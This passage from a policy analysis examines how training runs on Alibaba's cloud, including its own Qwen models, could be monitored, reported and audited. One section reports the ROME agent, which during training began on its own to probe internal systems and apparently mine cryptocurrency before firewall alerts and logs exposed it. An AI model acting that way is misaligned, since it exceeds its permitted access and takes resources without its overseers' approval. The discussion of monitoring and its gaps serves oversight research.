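Alibaba would still need to know who started a job. Egan and Heim raised the possibility of an AI system acquiring compute for itself, and wanted providers to confirm that a real legal entity was behind each request. The equivalent inside a company is a record of which employee approved a job and which programs may start one.

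Alibaba can check an outside customer's stated purpose only against the customer's pattern of use. It knows the purpose of Qwen's training because its own engineers chose the data and designed the model.

Monitoring works for both outside customers and Alibaba's own Qwen training. Heim and colleagues propose refining estimates from billing records with readings from the machines, such as how busy each chip was and how much data it exchanged. For Qwen, Alibaba can also check the training software's records.

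An outside customer might disguise a training run by changing how the chips communicate, but this wastes computing, which could be expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars. Splitting the run between several of one provider's sites doesn't help much, because the provider can see them all. Alibaba's management would not need either method, because it controls the records and could label a training run as something else.

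Alibaba would have more reason to hide a Qwen training run than a customer's, because it would be risking its license for its own benefit rather than someone else's. Self-reporting can still be useful, as it is in taxation, where companies calculate what they owe but tax offices can audit the figures and punish false ones.

Alibaba loses a fee when it closes a customer's account, but refusing service to Qwen would delay one of its own main products. Its managers might still refuse if they thought a model was dangerous, but they would be weighing the danger against their own plans, and no independent provider could overrule them.

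### One training run, ordered three ways

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, somewhat more than twice the estimate for Qwen3.8-Max. On 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilization, the run would take about 146 days:

(5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ (3.96 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second) ≈ 1.26 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

This run would cost about $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. The table compares the checks that apply when a Chinese start-up orders the run on Alibaba Cloud, when the Qwen laboratory carries it out in Alibaba's data centers in China, and when the laboratory rents the chips from a Malaysian company.

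| Check | Start-up on Alibaba Cloud | Qwen laboratory in China | Qwen laboratory in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rules in force | Alibaba verifies the start-up's identity | Nothing to verify | Under US rules, the provider must trace the customer to Alibaba |
| Duty to report the training run | None | None | None, but a US license application would disclose the customer and the amount of computing |
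| US chip licenses | Conditions on remote users if Alibaba uses newly licensed H200s | Conditions on Alibaba as buyer if it uses such chips | License needed |
| Proposed KYC rule with a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold | Alibaba reports the start-up | Alibaba reports itself, if the rule covers in-house training | The provider reports Alibaba, if Malaysia adopts the rule |
| Who can stop the run directly | Alibaba | Alibaba | The provider or Alibaba |

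Alibaba would know about the start-up's plan early, because customers have to ask its sales staff for a cluster of this size. No law would require it to tell anyone. The run would cross the proposed KYC rule's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 29 days, leaving almost four months in which an authority could ask questions or order a halt. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not cover the run.

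The start-up's $70 million would be about half a percent of Alibaba Cloud's revenue over those five months, so Alibaba could afford to refuse the customer, although its sales staff might not want to.

When the Qwen laboratory orders the same run on Alibaba Cloud, the chips and measurements are the same, but there is no separate company to raise a concern. China's network rules require logs, and its content regulator would review the model before a public launch. Alibaba would not need that review if it kept the model for internal use.

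Malaysia is the only one of the three cases where an existing rule requires an independent company to investigate Alibaba. Ten thousand H100s have a total processing performance of about 158 million, 13 times the US limit for unlicensed service to Chinese companies. If Alibaba stayed just below the limit at one provider, the training run would take more than five years. Alibaba would need to spread the work across at least 14 unrelated providers, and US officials might treat their sites as linked.

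Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate. This would also make Alibaba's total easier to check. If Alibaba owned the Malaysian chips itself, it would face the older license requirement that BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates.

But the US rule restricts Chinese access to computing based on the customer's nationality and the number of chips, so officials could refuse a harmless training run or license a dangerous one. If they refused, Alibaba could move the run to China, provided it had enough chips there, and the independent provider would no longer be involved. The export rule may therefore push Qwen's training to where screening is weakest.

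### How Alibaba's cloud caught its own agent

The December 2025 paper *Let It Flow* describes how the Alibaba team that built the ROME agent traced firewall alerts to the agent itself. The firewall had flagged apparent attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that suggested cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security breach, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs.

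The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the model was using tools and running code. Its logs showed that it had started these actions itself, although the instructions did not include them and the tasks did not require them. In response, the team created examples of safe behavior for later training and a system to test how the agent handled hidden security traps.

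Alibaba needed both the firewall alerts and the model's logs to find the cause. An independent cloud company would normally have had only the alerts. Its customer would have had the logs, but might never have examined them unless the cloud company passed on the warning. Because Alibaba had both, its staff could match them directly.

The disclosure still gives an outside authority little information. In its account of the incident, the team does not say when the first alert came, how many incidents there were or how much computing the mining used, and it does not mention telling a regulator. The case drew wider notice only in March 2026, more than two months after the paper appeared, with reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

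One voluntary disclosure shows that this kind of monitoring can work, but not how often it fails or how often a company finds a problem and keeps quiet. If Alibaba never publishes a second case, the reason could be better safeguards, weaker detection or the attention the first one attracted.

### Screening a competitor

Alibaba also has a conflict of interest when it screens an outside AI laboratory, because it would be collecting information about a competitor. In the example, the start-up must tell Alibaba how many chips it needs and for how long. If Alibaba guesses that the model will train on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did, it can calculate that the model has about 230 billion active parameters. It can also tell roughly when the model might launch from the date the rental ends.

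Alibaba would learn most of this just by selling the capacity. Screening would also tell it who owns the start-up, where its funding comes from and what it says it intends to build. A customer can decline to tell a supplier its plans, but would have less choice if the law required it to answer.

Alibaba could also use screening as a respectable excuse to delay a competitor. It could ask a start-up for another document or investigate a minor shareholder, and the start-up would have trouble telling whether Alibaba was being careful or stalling. A month's delay could matter in an industry where Alibaba released two flagship models within four months.

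*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses an economic model to show that, under certain conditions, a company that sells access to AI models and also competes with its customers can profit by giving them slower or less reliable service. It can do this without charging them more, so a regulator looking only at prices would miss it. The paper covers inference and applies its model to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, not Alibaba. The incentive would be similar in training, where customers depend even more on getting many chips at the same time.

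There is no public evidence that Alibaba has used customers' information against them or delayed their model training. It has a strong reason not to, since its revenue target depends on outside customers and a scandal could drive AI laboratories away. But a Chinese laboratory that leaves may not find a neutral cloud provider, because Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance also sell cloud services and develop models.

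This also complicates the detection of split training runs. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to find a customer that divides its work among them, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict this. In China, four competing model developers would be telling one another about the plans of a fifth. Reporting to a public authority would be better, because it could add up the providers' figures without passing them on. The authority could also set a deadline for screening decisions and hear appeals.

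### The case that integration helps

A combined provider and developer is arguably easier to oversee than two separate companies. Heim and colleagues concluded that an independent cloud provider could not confirm which data a model was trained on, or which safety tests the developer ran, without access to the customer's code and data. As Qwen's developer, Alibaba has that access.

Privacy is also less of an obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes objections that cloud KYC conflicts with privacy rules, and says large-scale customer monitoring may not be legally and commercially workable. Most of these objections do not apply when a company monitors its own laboratory, except where the training data contains personal information.

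An authority would also have fewer companies to deal with, and could send Alibaba one request for records of the chips, the training job and the finished model. If it ordered a halt, the cloud provider and the laboratory could not blame each other for failing to act. A start-up with little money might gamble on breaking the rules, but Alibaba would risk losing a large licensed business.

These are good arguments for requiring more of Alibaba, but not for leaving oversight to it. Because Alibaba both hosts and trains the models, it knows more about a run but has less reason to disclose anything embarrassing. The net effect on oversight therefore depends on whether an outsider can get the records. Without that access, better internal monitoring mainly helps Alibaba, as it did with ROME.

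An independent cloud provider also has mixed motives. The Malaysian provider in the example would earn $70 million from Alibaba and might prefer not to screen it closely. But the provider does not need the model to succeed, and under the US rule it could lose access to new chips if it ignored problems.

### A reporting duty on cluster owners

A duty that applies to whoever owns a large cluster does not require defining a customer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" such a cluster to report its location and computing power (quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*).

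The order would have missed the example run even if it had applied to Alibaba. Heim and colleagues give its threshold as 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and acknowledge that some clusters able to train frontier models would fall below it. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach a tenth of it, and even a full pod of Alibaba's HPN network, with 15,360 such chips, would reach only 15%. A threshold of 5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or about 5,000 H100s, would cover both.

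Knowing that a cluster exists also reveals little about how it is used. The order separately required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it included no method for checking those reports. China has a similar gap, since its surveys already cover how many chips a data center has but apparently not who uses them.

A useful reporting duty for Alibaba would cover individual jobs. It could require the company to report any job that passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the job ends, and to name the unit that ordered it and the machines it uses. Alibaba already needs most of this information to manage its clusters, so reporting it would take little extra work. Ensuring that the report is complete would be harder.

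### A compliance unit and outside auditors

Alibaba could assign reporting to a compliance unit separate from both the cloud's sales staff and the Qwen laboratory. The unit would need direct access to job records and the right to contact the regulator without permission from Eddie Wu, the chief executive, because both businesses report to him. It could also keep information about rival laboratories away from Qwen's developers. Such a unit would help against careless or overeager managers, but probably not against a decision by the board to hide a training run.

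Few AI companies have strong versions of such controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety plans of 12 companies. Seven received 0% on involving internal auditors, and Microsoft scored highest, with 50%. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

Outside auditors would be more independent, and they could use a simple accounting check. Suppose a site has 50,000 AI chips, or about 175 million chip-hours over the 146 days of the example run. If bills to outside customers account for 110 million hours and machine records show that the chips were idle for 20 million, Alibaba must explain the remaining 45 million. The example run needs about 35 million, so Alibaba could not hide it without falsifying other records as well.

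The check would be easier if the laboratory had to sign a contract with the cloud and receive invoices like any other customer. The prices might be artificial, but the invoices would record the hours and machines used. US banking law offers a precedent, since it restricts a bank's dealings with companies in the same group. Heim and colleagues suggest learning from how regulators handle corporations that own banks.

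Auditors have their own conflict of interest if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes accredited outside overseers for AI deployment, but leaves open how to handle accreditation, liability and conflicts of interest. The consultancy discloses an interest in the subject, so its proposal deserves some caution. One solution would be for the regulator to choose the auditor and for Alibaba to pay into a common fund.

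### Landlords and chip suppliers

A landlord could notice the example run from its electricity use. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw 15 to 20 megawatts for almost five months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022. The example run would use at least 100 times as much each day.

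High power use does not prove that a cluster is training a model, since scientific simulations can look similar. A landlord's power readings are more useful for checking Alibaba's reports. If Alibaba reports that a site's chips are idle, the site should not be drawing full power. A landlord can provide readings only for buildings that Alibaba leases, but an electricity company could provide them for buildings that Alibaba owns.

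Chip suppliers can count the chips they sell. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for chip producers and sellers to report transfers so that an authority could see who is able to train a large model. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), exporters using one license exception had to state the total power of a buyer's cluster and whether outside companies would use it. These statements describe the buyer's plans at the time of sale, which may later change.

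This check is becoming less useful for Alibaba as it replaces Nvidia's chips with T-Head's, because transfers from T-Head to Alibaba Cloud are internal. The first independent company to have a count of T-Head's chips would be the factory that makes them, and if that factory is in China, only Chinese authorities could easily demand the figures.

### International verification

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect cloud companies' customer files, usage logs and system settings. For Qwen, the usage logs would matter most, because Alibaba may not keep a customer file on itself.

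China would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centers, and the United States would probably feel the same about its own. There is a limited precedent. After years of refusing, China agreed in 2022 to let US inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, because the companies would otherwise have had to leave US stock exchanges. An agreement on AI would need a comparable reward or threat, and the records involved would be more sensitive.

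Technology could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Some AI chips have a protected area that can run a program and sign a statement about what it did. Heim and colleagues describe how a developer might use this to prove that it ran a certain safety test without revealing the model, but the methods were not yet ready for routine use. Alibaba's move to T-Head chips makes this harder because inspectors would have to trust a signature from a chip that Alibaba designed. They would need to examine the chip's design or take their own measurements.

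Whistleblowers could reveal a run that is missing from every official record. The UN brief lists legal protection for them as a verification method. A training run of this size involves many engineers, so it would be hard to keep secret if they could report it safely.

### How Google compares

Google has much the same conflict as Alibaba. It trains its Gemini models on its own cloud, designs its own AI chips and rents computing to competing developers. It has invested in one of them, Anthropic, much as Alibaba has invested in Moonshot. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024.

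US rules have not solved the problem of in-house training either. The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule targeted foreign customers, so it would not have covered Google's training of Gemini. The 2023 executive order would have required Google to report its largest clusters and training runs, but only until the order was revoked. California's frontier model law and the EU's AI Act put duties on the developer, and neither relies on an independent cloud provider to check that the developer meets them.

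Google discloses more than Alibaba. It has published a framework for testing and handling dangerous abilities, although it was one of ten companies out of 12 that scored 25% or less for board-level oversight of risk. Alibaba faces more outside scrutiny over chips. Unlike Google, which is American and has its own chips, it needs US approval for advanced American chips and must accept conditions on their use.

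A bill in Congress, the Secure AI Act, would instead require developers of covered frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them, according to King &amp; Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Government testers could then examine a model's abilities directly, whether the developer owned the cloud or rented it. They would still depend on the developer to tell them the model exists, unless someone also tracked large training runs.
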